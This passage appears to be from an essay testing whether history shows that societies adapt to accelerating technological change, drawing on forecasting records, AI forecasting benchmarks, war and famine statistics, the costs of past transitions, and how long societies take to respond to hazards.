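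The conclusion is also too broad if it means that no part of history can be predicted. Everyone who will be seventy in 2050 is already alive, and no discovery made tomorrow will change how many of them were born. Popper accepted this, and claimed only that we can't predict history to the extent that new knowledge shapes it.

When useful discoveries were rare and spread slowly, a forecaster could ignore them for a lifetime and still be right about most things. As discoveries arrive and come into use faster, forecasts that leave them out go wrong sooner. If this is correct, acceleration reduces how far ahead forecasters can predict, even if they become no less skilful.

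Forecasts about AI face this problem because experts can infer only so much about later systems from how today's work. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society stem largely from differing views about how technology and history develop, rather than from technical disagreements. Such views have been unreliable before. In 1909 Henry Adams predicted that by 2025 or earlier, the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". But Fisher and Severini probably understate how much evidence can help resolve these disputes. Since they wrote in January 2025, AI systems have succeeded at tasks, including forecasting, that sceptics had expected to remain beyond them.

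### How well forecasters have done

Few old forecasts can be scored by the same rules as recent ones, which makes it hard to test whether foresight has declined by comparing similar forecasts from, say, 1850, 1950 and 2000. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviews earlier attempts to score predictions that looked ten years or more ahead, and finds little to learn from them confidently. One difficulty is that nobody can say afterwards whether a vague forecast came true.

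Forecasts that can be scored have a mixed record. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived on time. In computing and communications the figure was about 80 per cent, which Albright attributed to steady trends that could be extended. This supports the objection to Popper, since Kahn and Wiener did best where progress was rapid but regular. Rapid progress alone does not make forecasts fail, but a change in the trend usually does.

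The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the most careful tests of expert forecasts about politics. In his main study, specialists forecasting one to five years ahead struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and accuracy fell over longer periods. A few questions covered much longer periods, and the last 25-year forecasts could be scored only in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change.

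For each forecast, the researchers calculated the error as

(*f* − *x*)²

where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. They also did better than a rule that always predicted no change, at both 10 and 25 years. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage, and accuracy declined two and a half times as fast with distance.

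These results show that some foresight is possible a quarter of a century ahead, but the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and all the nuclear changes they had to foresee came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. More importantly, Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance". A specialist can say which countries want a bomb and have the means to build one, and those facts often hold for decades. The study leaves out fast-changing subjects, which matter most to anyone worried about acceleration.

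AI systems have recently become very good at short-range forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. On a question where the event happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability divided by the professionals' probability, so zero is a draw. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged about −20, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the bots improved to −1.25 in spring 2026 and to −0.26 in the summer. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would arise by chance more than nine times in ten. The best individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot.

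A second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), similarly reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. This comparison is less direct, because the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. The results have changed some minds, including that of Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

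None of this tests long-range forecasting. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the number of vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 as a typical question, and every question in that round had an answer by May. Nobody will be able to confirm whether today's AI systems can forecast ten years ahead until the late 2030s. They already make forecasting a few months ahead cheaper, since a government department could put thousands of questions to a bot but could never hire enough professionals to answer them all.

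The forecasting record therefore gives step 2 little support, because no one has shown that foresight kept up with acceleration, and Popper's argument gives reason to think it may not have. Collective expertise and legibility support the step much better. Both grew during the nineteenth century, when output accelerated most clearly, and have kept growing since. But they belong to specialists and officials rather than the public, so they protect a society only if its institutions can find the right specialists, recognise good advice and act on it in time.

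## Whether societies have become harder to govern, and what transitions cost

A government can have good advice and still be unable to act on it. In the worst cases the state collapses, as Somalia's did in 1991, and for years nobody collects taxes or runs a national court. More often the state survives but cannot stop armed groups from fighting, get food to starving people or enforce its own laws. If acceleration makes societies harder to govern, these failures should have become more common as technological change sped up.

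Researchers have compiled long series of figures for several of them. The nineteenth century matters most here because output accelerated most clearly then.

### The reach of the state

Political scientists usually divide state capacity into raising revenue, keeping order and administering policy. In 2021 Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman combined 21 indicators of these abilities into an index, but it begins in 1960, far too late to cover the Industrial Revolution. Tax records go back further. The economist Thomas Piketty found that tax revenue was less than a tenth of national income in Britain, France, Sweden and the United States throughout the nineteenth century. By the 1980s it was about 30 per cent in the United States, 40 per cent in Britain and half or slightly more in France and Sweden.

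The tax share is an imperfect measure of power because it also depends on what voters want from the state. Still, no government can collect 40 per cent of national income unless it can find its taxpayers and most of them pay. Modern record-keeping made this easier, since an employer with a payroll can deduct tax before paying the worker. But the increase came mainly between 1914 and 1980, with two world wars and the growth of welfare states. The share stayed low during the century of clearest acceleration. Many of the poorest countries still collect less than 15 per cent of output.

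Homicide rates give a rough idea of how well states keep order. The criminologist Manuel Eisner gathered estimates from court and coroners' records, which suggest that between 20 and 50 people per 100,000 died by homicide each year in much of late medieval western Europe. By the middle of the twentieth century the figure was about 1. The medieval figures are uncertain, because clerks missed some killings and historians have to guess how many people lived in each town. Industrial acceleration didn't reverse the decline, but it can't explain much of it, because most of the fall had happened by 1800, before industry spread.

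Law enforcement has become less effective in some places. American police reported solving about nine in ten murders in the early 1960s and little more than half around 2020. Looser standards for closing a case in the 1960s may explain part of the decline, but probably not all of it.

### Famines, disasters and financial crises

Alex de Waal, who studies famine, calculated that great famines killed nearly a million people a year on average in the century or so after 1870, and about 75,000 a year in the decades after 1980. World population grew severalfold in the meantime, so each person's risk fell even more. The totals are uncertain because famine tends to disrupt the registries that record deaths. For the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, serious estimates run from about 15 million deaths to more than 40 million. But errors of that size are too small to account for a fall of more than nine-tenths.

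Governments in the nineteenth century did badly at preventing famine. About a million people died in Ireland after the potato crop failed in 1845, although Ireland belonged to the United Kingdom, then the most industrialised state in the world. In the late 1870s, droughts led to famines that killed well over ten million people in India and northern China. India's British rulers had telegraphs to report a failed harvest and railways to move grain, but many officials were reluctant to interfere with the grain trade or spend much on relief. The tools for preventing famine existed long before governments used them reliably. Governments still don't always use them, and famine returned to Sudan in 2024, during a civil war.

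Deaths from natural disasters have fallen similarly, from about half a million a year in the 1920s to about 50,000 in the 2010s. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few enormous droughts and floods, mostly in China, dominate the early figures, and the usual database counts people who starved in droughts, so it partly repeats the famine series. But the database also misses many small disasters from the early decades, so the real decline may have been larger.

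Financial crises have become more common. In 2001 the economists Michael Bordo, Barry Eichengreen and two colleagues found that banking and currency crises were about twice as frequent from 1973 to 1997 as between 1880 and the First World War. Only the years between the world wars were comparably bad. Crises had not grown longer or costlier, but the data predate the crash of 2008. Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia, economists at the International Monetary Fund, later counted 151 systemic banking crises between 1970 and 2017.

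Hardly any banking crises occurred between 1945 and 1970, even though technology was changing quickly, because governments tightly controlled banks and the movement of money across borders. They then relaxed those controls. Faster communications help a panic spread, but the frequency of crises seems to depend more on what governments permit than on the pace of invention.

### Whether war has declined

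Scholars disagree about what the record of war shows. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that most kinds of violence have declined over the centuries, and that wars between great powers or between developed countries have almost disappeared since 1945. The historian John Gaddis had already named this period the Long Peace. Millions of people still died in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere during it, but the great powers avoided fighting each other directly on the scale of the world wars.

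Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, called the Long Peace a statistical illusion. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 conflicts since the year 1 and found that those killing at least 5 million people began about 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts arrive at random and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none for *t* years is

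*P* = *e*^(−*t*/93)

This gives about a 52 per cent chance of sixty years without a huge war, so such a period would be unsurprising even if the risk had never changed.

Cirillo and Taleb's figures for early wars are very rough. Historians often put the death toll of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at about 13 million, partly because later tax records listed far fewer people. But the rebellion also left fewer officials to count them, and the true toll may have been a tenth of that. Cirillo and Taleb repeated their analysis with different estimates and with some conflicts left out, and still found that extremely large wars fit the normal pattern.

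In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an essay by Taleb, Pinker objects that the Long Peace is a fact about the past and was never a forecast. He also thinks luck is an unlikely explanation, because so much else changed along with the number of wars. Developed countries cut conscription, spent a smaller share of their income on their armies, and stopped planning wars against each other. Conquering territory also became less common. Some of this evidence has weakened since Pinker wrote. Russia has tried to conquer much of Ukraine, and several European countries have brought back conscription.

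The computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked in 2018 how long the peace would have to last before anyone could tell it from luck. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) explains the test, which uses a standard list of 95 wars between states and counts a war as large if at least 26,625 people died in battle. A quarter of the wars meet that threshold.

| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
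|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Long quiet periods are normal because wars differ so much in size, so the slowdown is less impressive than it looks. Among the bigger wars, the chance of a war with *x* deaths is roughly proportional to *x*^−1.53, so wars above a given size are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that size. Human heights, by contrast, cluster near the average, and no adult is ten times as tall as another.

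Clauset tested how often chance alone would produce such a peace by keeping the wars' real starting dates and giving each war a size drawn at random from the whole list. Because the draw ignored the date, the simulated histories had no underlying trend, yet 62 per cent of them still contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. Clauset also ran the simulations forward and found that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another century after 2003 to stand out clearly from chance. In a 2018 Nautilus interview, *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset gave a range of 100 to 140 years.

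Clauset's analysis could easily have missed a moderate fall in the risk of large wars, because the list contains only 24 of them. He claims only to have ruled out a dramatic fall. He considers himself an optimist, because there is good evidence that alliances, trade and democracy reduce the risk of war. If the risk did stay constant, that is a mixed result for the argument from history, because aircraft and nuclear weapons did not make large wars more frequent, but two centuries of growing wealth and knowledge did not make states better at preventing them.

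The list of wars may also be misleading. It generally counts a nineteenth-century war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, points out that the list therefore contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when European armies were conquering large parts of both. It also omits the American Civil War. These gaps make the nineteenth century look too peaceful and hide any later improvement.

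Spagat and colleagues used a newer list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. Up to 1950, about 1.34 wars began each year. That rate would have produced about 82 wars in the next 61 years, but there were 49, and the probability of so few by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. Among wars with more than 4,178 battlefield deaths, there were 28 instead of an expected 40, which would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker for larger wars because there are fewer of them to compare.

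They trace the change to the Korean War (1950–1953). North and South Korea each tried to take over the other with the help of powerful allies, and both attempts ended in disaster. Afterwards, the great powers were more careful to keep their wars limited. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also found 1950 to be the most likely turning point, even though they used the older list of wars between states. They modelled wars of every size instead of concentrating on the largest.

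Researchers also disagree about whether to divide war deaths by world population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, estimated the probability that war had become less severe after each possible turning point. The average probability never rose above 37 per cent using raw deaths, but it passed 66 per cent once he divided by population, and 1947 became the most likely turning point. Clauset objects that this adjustment assumes a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen bloodier. Spagat and colleagues compare the adjustment with murder rates. India has far more murders than El Salvador, but in 2018 a person in India was much less likely to be murdered.

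The number of wars seems more relevant to governability than deaths per head, because each war is a failure to settle or contain a dispute, no matter how many people live elsewhere. Deaths per head are the right measure of how safe a century was to live in. The newer list shows a real improvement in the number of wars after 1950, and it shows that wars began most often in the nineteenth century, at about 1.5 a year.

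The improvement may not last. The University of York's *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020) reported that the world had become more peaceful over the previous thirty years. But Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year, including 76,500 in deliberate attacks on civilians, many of them in Sudan. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), also using UCDP data, puts the total above 255,000, so even current figures are uncertain.

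### Nuclear near-misses

Counting past wars cannot show how likely a nuclear war was. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By later accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for use, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated five incoming missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

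In 1979 officers checked radar and satellite data, as a good system should allow, and found no missiles. This supports the optimistic view that the safeguards worked each time. The other two incidents are less reassuring because so much depended on who happened to be present.

The long absence of nuclear war does not prove that the risk was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the probability of avoiding one for those 77 years would have been 46 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would have been about 21 per cent. Most people would consider either risk intolerably high, yet at either level the world could easily have avoided nuclear war for this long.

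Pinker accepts that war can become less likely while the worst possible war becomes more destructive, and he concludes that it is then meaningless to ask whether the world is safer overall. That seems too strong, since people often have to weigh a small chance of disaster against frequent smaller losses, but he is right that a fall in the number of wars is not enough to show that the world is safer.

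Recovery from a collapse might also be harder than it used to be. In *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, the historian describes how states from Greece to western Iran collapsed around 1200 BCE and took centuries to recover. Later collapses were larger, but recovery was faster, partly because some regions always escaped. Morris thinks the remaining nuclear weapons could match the fighting of the Second World War in a single day. After such a war, there might be no unaffected region to help the rest recover.

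### The first farmers

Averages over long periods can also hide what happened to the people who lived through a transition. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a 2026 post by the researcher David Manheim on the forum LessWrong, argues that farming and industry harmed most of the people they first affected, although both eventually brought great benefits. To find more cases, Manheim asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations and then whether each might have been harmful at first. Writing, for example, at first mainly served palaces and tax collectors, and iron made better weapons as well as better ploughs. Manheim admits that the question was leading, so the case depends mostly on farming and industry.

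Archaeologists have good evidence that health got worse when people took up farming. Bones and teeth preserve signs of poor nutrition and childhood illness, such as grooves in the enamel. A 1984 volume edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos found declining health in 19 of 21 societies that made the change. Amanda Mummert and colleagues reviewed later studies in 2011, and most again showed that adults became shorter. Farmers often depended on a single crop that lacked important nutrients, and they lived close together, which helped diseases spread.

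In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues used DNA from 167 ancient skeletons to test whether the first European farmers were shorter only because they had different ancestors. They compared each person's height with the height predicted from their genes, and found that early farmers were still about 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected, relative to the hunter-gatherers before them. People regained most of that height by the Iron Age. The essay's figure of ten thousand years of worse health therefore looks too long for Europe, at least judging by height, though the period still lasted thousands of years.

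Skeletons can also mislead because a disease marks bone only if the patient lives long enough, as the anthropologist James Wood and three colleagues pointed out in 1992. A skeleton without marks may have belonged to someone healthy or to someone who died quickly, and more marks could mean that more people were surviving illness. Damaged bones are therefore not always proof of a worse life, though shorter adults are harder to explain this way.

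One reader of the essay objected that farming allowed far more people to exist, and that most of them probably had lives worth living. Whether that makes up for worse health depends on how one values extra lives, which can't be determined from skeletal remains. The larger population would also have done little for individual farmers who had poor health or failed harvests. Another reader argued that farmers at least gained larger families and more security, but dropped the point after Manheim replied that others taxed away the surplus and that crops often failed.

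Nobody managed the transition to farming. The first states appeared thousands of years after the first farms, so no government existed to notice that people were getting shorter or to respond. Each family probably had sensible reasons for planting a little more than its parents had. By the time the population had grown, going back to hunting would have meant starvation for most people.

### Britain from 1780 to 1870

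Manheim's essay overstates factory employment in Britain when it puts more than a third of the population in factories in 1840. More than a third of workers were in industry broadly defined, but most of them worked in small workshops, in mines, on building sites or at home. Textile factories, by far the most important kind, employed about 420,000 people in 1839, in a country of more than 26 million.

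Wage data support the view that the gains were slow to reach workers. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12 per cent. Charles Feinstein had reached a similar conclusion in 1998. Gregory Clark's figures for building workers show a larger increase, mainly because he measures prices differently. After 1840, wages grew faster than output per worker, and by 1900 they had more than doubled.

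Some workers lost much more than average wages show. Handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home, earned less than half as much a week in the early 1830s as in 1805, because power looms and competition from new weavers drove down the price of their work. A weaver who was thirty in 1805 was unlikely to live long enough to see conditions improve. Children also started work younger during the early decades of industrialisation, according to Jane Humphries's study of more than 600 working-class autobiographies.

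The clearest harm was in death rates, mainly in the towns. Life expectancy in England rose from about 36 years in the 1780s to about 40 in the 1820s, then hardly improved for forty years. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that in large provincial towns it fell from about 35 in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, and did not clearly pass its earlier level until the 1870s. Mortality therefore got much worse in the growing industrial towns, but it did not "shoot up" across the country, as the essay says it did.

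The evidence from height is less certain. Roderick Floud and colleagues found that British soldiers born around 1850 were shorter than those born in the 1820s, which suggests that children were eating worse or falling ill more often. But the soldiers were volunteers, and Guinnane and two fellow economists warned in 2017 that taller and healthier men might have stopped joining the army as civilian jobs improved. That would make recruits shorter even if average height in the population had not fallen.

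One reader of the essay suggested that many of these harms were old. Deaths had exceeded births in large cities since Roman times, and poor families had always put their children to work. This is a fair objection to blaming industry for every death in Manchester, but it doesn't explain why life expectancy in the large towns dropped within a decade, or why children started work younger than before.

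### Vaccines, sewers and bicycles

Some technologies helped people almost immediately. Manheim gives vaccines, sanitation and infection control as the strongest examples, and adds refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles. Vaccines have occasionally done harm. In 1955, an American manufacturer failed to kill the virus in some batches of polio vaccine, and children who received them caught the disease. But the vaccine was an enormous benefit when made properly.

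Manheim suggests that a technology tends to be good from the start if it directly gives people something they need. If it works by changing how people produce things or organise themselves, it tends to strengthen those who already have power, who may use it at others' expense. A washing machine saves its owner hours of work without giving anyone control over her. The power loom made cloth cheaper, but it gave mill owners an advantage over weavers.

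The distinction is useful, but some cases don't fit it neatly. Electricity reorganised production as thoroughly as steam did, but one reader pointed out that it brought obvious benefits to the people it reached and fairly little harm to those who had to wait. Sewers needed powerful authorities to tax residents and dig up streets. Another reader argued that sanitation can cause poverty if it arrives before better farming, since more people then survive than the land can feed. Manheim asked for evidence, and the only example under discussion was the Black Death, which raised wages by killing so many workers. This example shows that a smaller population can be richer, but it doesn't show that sanitation made countries poor.

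A stronger objection is that institutions have improved. One reader compared AI with oil, which has fed corruption and civil war in some countries but made Norway rich, because Norway already had a capable government. Manheim replied that Norway also had a large economy apart from oil, so the new wealth never overwhelmed the rest of the economy. But he agreed that institutions matter, and that regulation stopped the worst abuses of the Industrial Revolution. He still gives odds of 2 to 1 that, even if advanced AI turns out reasonably well, people will later agree that it did more harm than good for a time.

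### What "managed" means, and for whom

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, defends the more hopeful reading. He argues that past disruptive changes always "eventually became governable through new norms and institutions", and lists seven of them, from the invention of writing to the internet. He says states and markets absorbed one of these, the Columbian Exchange, which moved people, crops, animals and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492.

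European states and markets survived the colonisation of the Americas, but the Aztec and Inca states were gone within fifty years of Columbus's first voyage. On many estimates, 80 to 90 per cent of the people of the Americas died within about 150 years, mostly from diseases that Europeans and Africans brought with them, with war and forced labour adding to the losses. The survival of some government is therefore too weak a test of whether a change was governable, because nearly every disaster in history would meet it.

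The same problem arises in the nineteenth century. Steamships, railways and modern guns made European states more capable and helped them destroy other states. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns killed about 10,000 opponents in a morning and lost about 50 soldiers. British institutions were coping well with technological change, but the Sudanese state collapsed because it faced an enemy that had industrialised first.

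"Managed" is a fairer word for Britain itself. The state survived without a revolution, wages eventually rose and the large towns became much healthier. But the people who suffered most were often not the ones who benefited, and they had little influence over how soon conditions improved. Most working men in Manchester could not vote in national elections before 1867. Szreter argues that small property owners had long voted to keep local taxes down, so towns began spending heavily on water and sewers only after poorer residents gained more say in local elections.

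The word fits far more people in the second half of the twentieth century. Famine and disaster killed a much smaller share of humanity, and conventional wars broke out less often. Many poor countries shared in these gains, though the people of Sudan could reasonably reject the description today. These results are a problem for step 2 because the best of them come from a period of fast but fairly steady growth. When output was accelerating most clearly, wars were frequent, famines killed millions, and life expectancy fell in the fastest-growing British towns.

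## Whether the ability to adapt grows with the pace of change

According to step 3 of the argument from history, the record is good because people's ability to adapt grew along with change. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, defends this view. He accepts that change keeps getting faster but thinks people have been getting better at adapting, "even relative to the pace of change".

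According to Crawford, modern societies detect problems earlier because scientists constantly measure so much. Societies can also respond faster, since news travels instantly, ships and aircraft can carry supplies almost anywhere, and factories can switch to making whatever people need. Crawford argues that societies adapt faster as change speeds up, whereas Toffler and others who expected change to overwhelm people assumed that the speed of adaptation was fixed.

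He says his examples are the ones that came to mind, and admits that he may have noticed only those that fit his argument. They mostly concern technology and institutions, so they do not address Toffler's claim about the strain on individuals.

### Famine, influenza and two jaw diseases

Crawford's starkest example is the Irish famine of the 1840s. Ireland lost roughly a quarter of its population to death and emigration, and Crawford asks whether any modern event has caused a comparable loss in a developed country. Latvia has lost almost 30 per cent of its people since 1990, but because of emigration and low birth rates rather than famine. He is right that people in rich countries no longer starve on this scale.

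Slow adaptation was less clearly the problem in Ireland. The British government bought American maize within months of the first crop failure, and by July 1847 public soup kitchens were feeding about three million people a day. The government closed them that autumn, although the famine lasted several more years. It could evidently deliver relief but, as later in India, was unwilling to keep paying for it.

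Comparing the influenza pandemic of 1918 with the covid pandemic of 2020 gives better support for Crawford's view. Doctors in 1918 did not know what caused influenza, and researchers did not isolate the virus from a human patient until 1933. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus less than two weeks after the first public announcement of the outbreak, and Britain began mass vaccination that December.

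The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, while the World Health Organization estimated that covid caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, or 0.2 per cent of humanity. The death tolls are weaker evidence than the vaccine because the viruses differed. The 1918 strain killed many healthy young adults, while covid mostly killed the old.

Crawford's remaining comparison is between two industrial poisons that destroyed workers' jaws. White phosphorus matches appeared around 1830, and he dates their widespread prohibition to 1912. Factories began using radium paint on watch dials in about 1914 and had stopped by 1960 or perhaps 1970. Society therefore took 82 years to get rid of the matches and at most 56 to do the same with the paint.

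### How much changes before society reacts

A shorter response lag does not by itself prove Crawford's claim, which is about adaptation relative to the pace of change. If a government reacts in half the time but the world changes three times as fast, more will have changed before it acts. The relevant quantity is

*M* = *p* × *L*

where *p* is the pace of change, *L* is the response lag and *M* is how much changes before society reacts. Relative adaptation improves only if *M* falls, which requires *L* to shrink by a larger factor than *p* grows.

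On Crawford's dates, the lag fell from 82 years for matches to between 46 and 56 for radium, a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. If the pace of change rose by more than that, society did worse with radium than with matches. Angus Maddison's estimates of world output provide a rough test. Output grew about three and a half times between 1830 and 1912, about threefold between 1914 and 1960, and about fivefold between 1914 and 1970. By this measure, society did slightly better with radium if radium paint disappeared by 1960, but much worse if it lasted until 1970.

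The result depends even more on what counts as the start and end of the lag. Crawford starts the lag at the invention, but nobody can respond to a harm before it appears. He ends it when the product disappears, although a change in how people use the product may be enough to prevent the harm. Radium painters fell ill because they shaped their brushes with their lips. Factories largely ended this practice in the late 1920s, and studies found hardly any radium-related bone cancer among women who started the work afterwards.

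| Hazard | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Invention, about 1830 | Prohibitive US tax, 1912 | 82 years |
| Matches | Early medical report, 1845 | Finland's ban, 1872 | 27 years |
| Radium paint | First use, about 1914 | Phase-out, 1960 to 1970 | 46 to 56 years |
| Radium paint | Early medical report, 1924 | End of lip-pointing, late 1920s | about 5 years |

If we measure both lags from the medical report to the first effective measure, the lag shrank by a factor of about five, and Crawford's case looks much stronger than he made it. But someone who compared Finland's ban with the final phase-out of radium paint could conclude that the lag had doubled. The result depends so heavily on which dates we choose that these two cases cannot establish a trend.

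For a harm that spreads exponentially, *M* has a simple meaning. If the harm doubles every *d* days, then *L*/*d* is the number of doublings before society reacts, and the harm grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

A government can react far faster than its predecessors did to phosphorus and still be too late. In Britain in March 2020, covid infections were doubling about every three days, so a week's delay allowed them to grow roughly fivefold. The effect on deaths was smaller because people had already begun to stay at home. Even so, the official inquiry concluded in 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier could have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England, nearly half of those in the first wave.

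### Larger samples

Drug withdrawals provide a much larger sample than matches and paint. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew for safety reasons, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. It gives the dates when each drug went on sale, when someone first reported the side effect, and when the drug was first withdrawn in any country.

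The typical wait between the first report of side effects and a drug's first withdrawal was six years for all the drugs and three for those launched after 1960, although it did not consistently shorten within the later group. Doctors reported side effects sooner for newer drugs, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that earlier reports did not lead to faster action.

The way the sample was built further weakens Crawford's case. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the list only if some country had withdrawn it by 2013, so its recorded wait could not exceed eight years. This makes recent waits look shorter than they are. On the other hand, the list omits an important success, which is that dangerous drugs that fail safety tests never reach the public. Many governments demanded stricter tests after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960.

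Withdrawal is also not always the best response. The longest wait in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, an earlier study by the same team, was 56 years, from the first reported death due to phenobarbital in 1929 to its withdrawal in Sweden in 1985. Doctors elsewhere still prescribe phenobarbital for epilepsy, and the WHO lists it as an essential medicine.

Disease outbreaks provide a fairer test because researchers can measure delays in days. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, studied 347 outbreaks. The typical outbreak went undiscovered for 20 days, and the public heard about it after 32. The delay before discovery fell by an average of 5.5 per cent a year and the delay before public communication by only 2.5 per cent, though progress slowed after 2010.

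These figures allow a rough calculation of *M*. The number of airline passengers, one indicator of how easily a disease can spread, rose from about 1.4 billion in 1996 to 3.2 billion in 2014, a factor of 2.3. Over the same 18 years, the delay in discovery would shrink to 36 per cent of its original length at 5.5 per cent a year, and the delay in communication would shrink to 63 per cent at 2.5 per cent a year. Multiplying by 2.3 gives about 0.8 for discovery and 1.5 for communication. Scientists therefore more than kept up with the growth in travel, but the world as a whole fell behind if people could not act until someone told them about an outbreak.

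How soon the public learns of an outbreak depends on politics as well as technology. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links shorter reporting delays to internet use and a free press. It also describes China's handling of SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease. The health ministry reported the outbreak in February 2003 and later acknowledged that it had begun the previous November. The disease went on to infect more than 8,000 people in 29 countries.

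Faster reporting might not have stopped the 2009 influenza pandemic. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* estimates that more urgent testing in California could have brought the global alert forward by about a week, to 18 April. By then, Easter travellers had helped spread the virus throughout Mexico and the United States. Surveillance still worked much better than it had for HIV, which took years to identify.

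Societies have a worse record with environmental hazards. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* gathers more than thirty case histories in two volumes, published in 2001 and 2013. *Twelve late lessons*, which draws conclusions from the first volume, reports that the gap between identifying a problem and acting on it often lasted decades, and in some cases more than a century.

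Asbestos is the most notorious case. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned about its dust in 1898. Britain regulated the dust in some factories in 1931 and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, while the United States took until 2024. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* puts the American delay at 126 years and blames, among others, industry groups that cast doubt on the science. The US Environmental Protection Agency had tried to ban most uses in 1989, but a court overturned the rule in 1991.

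The European Environment Agency acknowledges that in most of its cases, nobody took preventive action despite early warnings. Hazards that governments dealt with promptly are therefore largely missing, so such histories are not evidence of how long societies usually take to respond. The cases do show that very long delays continued well into the period in which Crawford sees improvement.

The European Environment Agency also disputes part of his favourite example of detection. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists found a hole in the layer over Antarctica that no one had predicted. The agency calls the find "essentially serendipitous" because it came from research with another purpose. Still, governments agreed to restrict the gases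 in 1987, one of the fastest responses on record to a global problem.

### Why control sometimes catches up

The sociologist James Beniger described a mechanism that could make step 3 true. In *The Control Revolution* (1986), he argued that steam power moved goods and people faster than nineteenth-century organisations could keep track of them. Businesses and governments resolved this crisis of control by inventing better ways to handle information.

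In October 1841, two passenger trains on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts collided head-on, killing two people and injuring seventeen. The line was too long for one manager to oversee in person, the way an owner might oversee a workshop. Soon afterwards the company divided it into sections, put an officer in charge of each, and set precise timetables and reporting rules. Railways later used the telegraph to track trains, and in 1883 the American companies adopted standard time zones.

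Beniger found the same sequence elsewhere in the economy. When factories could produce more than local shops could sell, firms developed national brands, advertising and market research. By 1890, the census office was counting Americans with punched cards because clerks could no longer process the returns fast enough by hand. Each increase in speed created a demand for control, and often the money to pay for it, which is the kind of cause step 3 requires.

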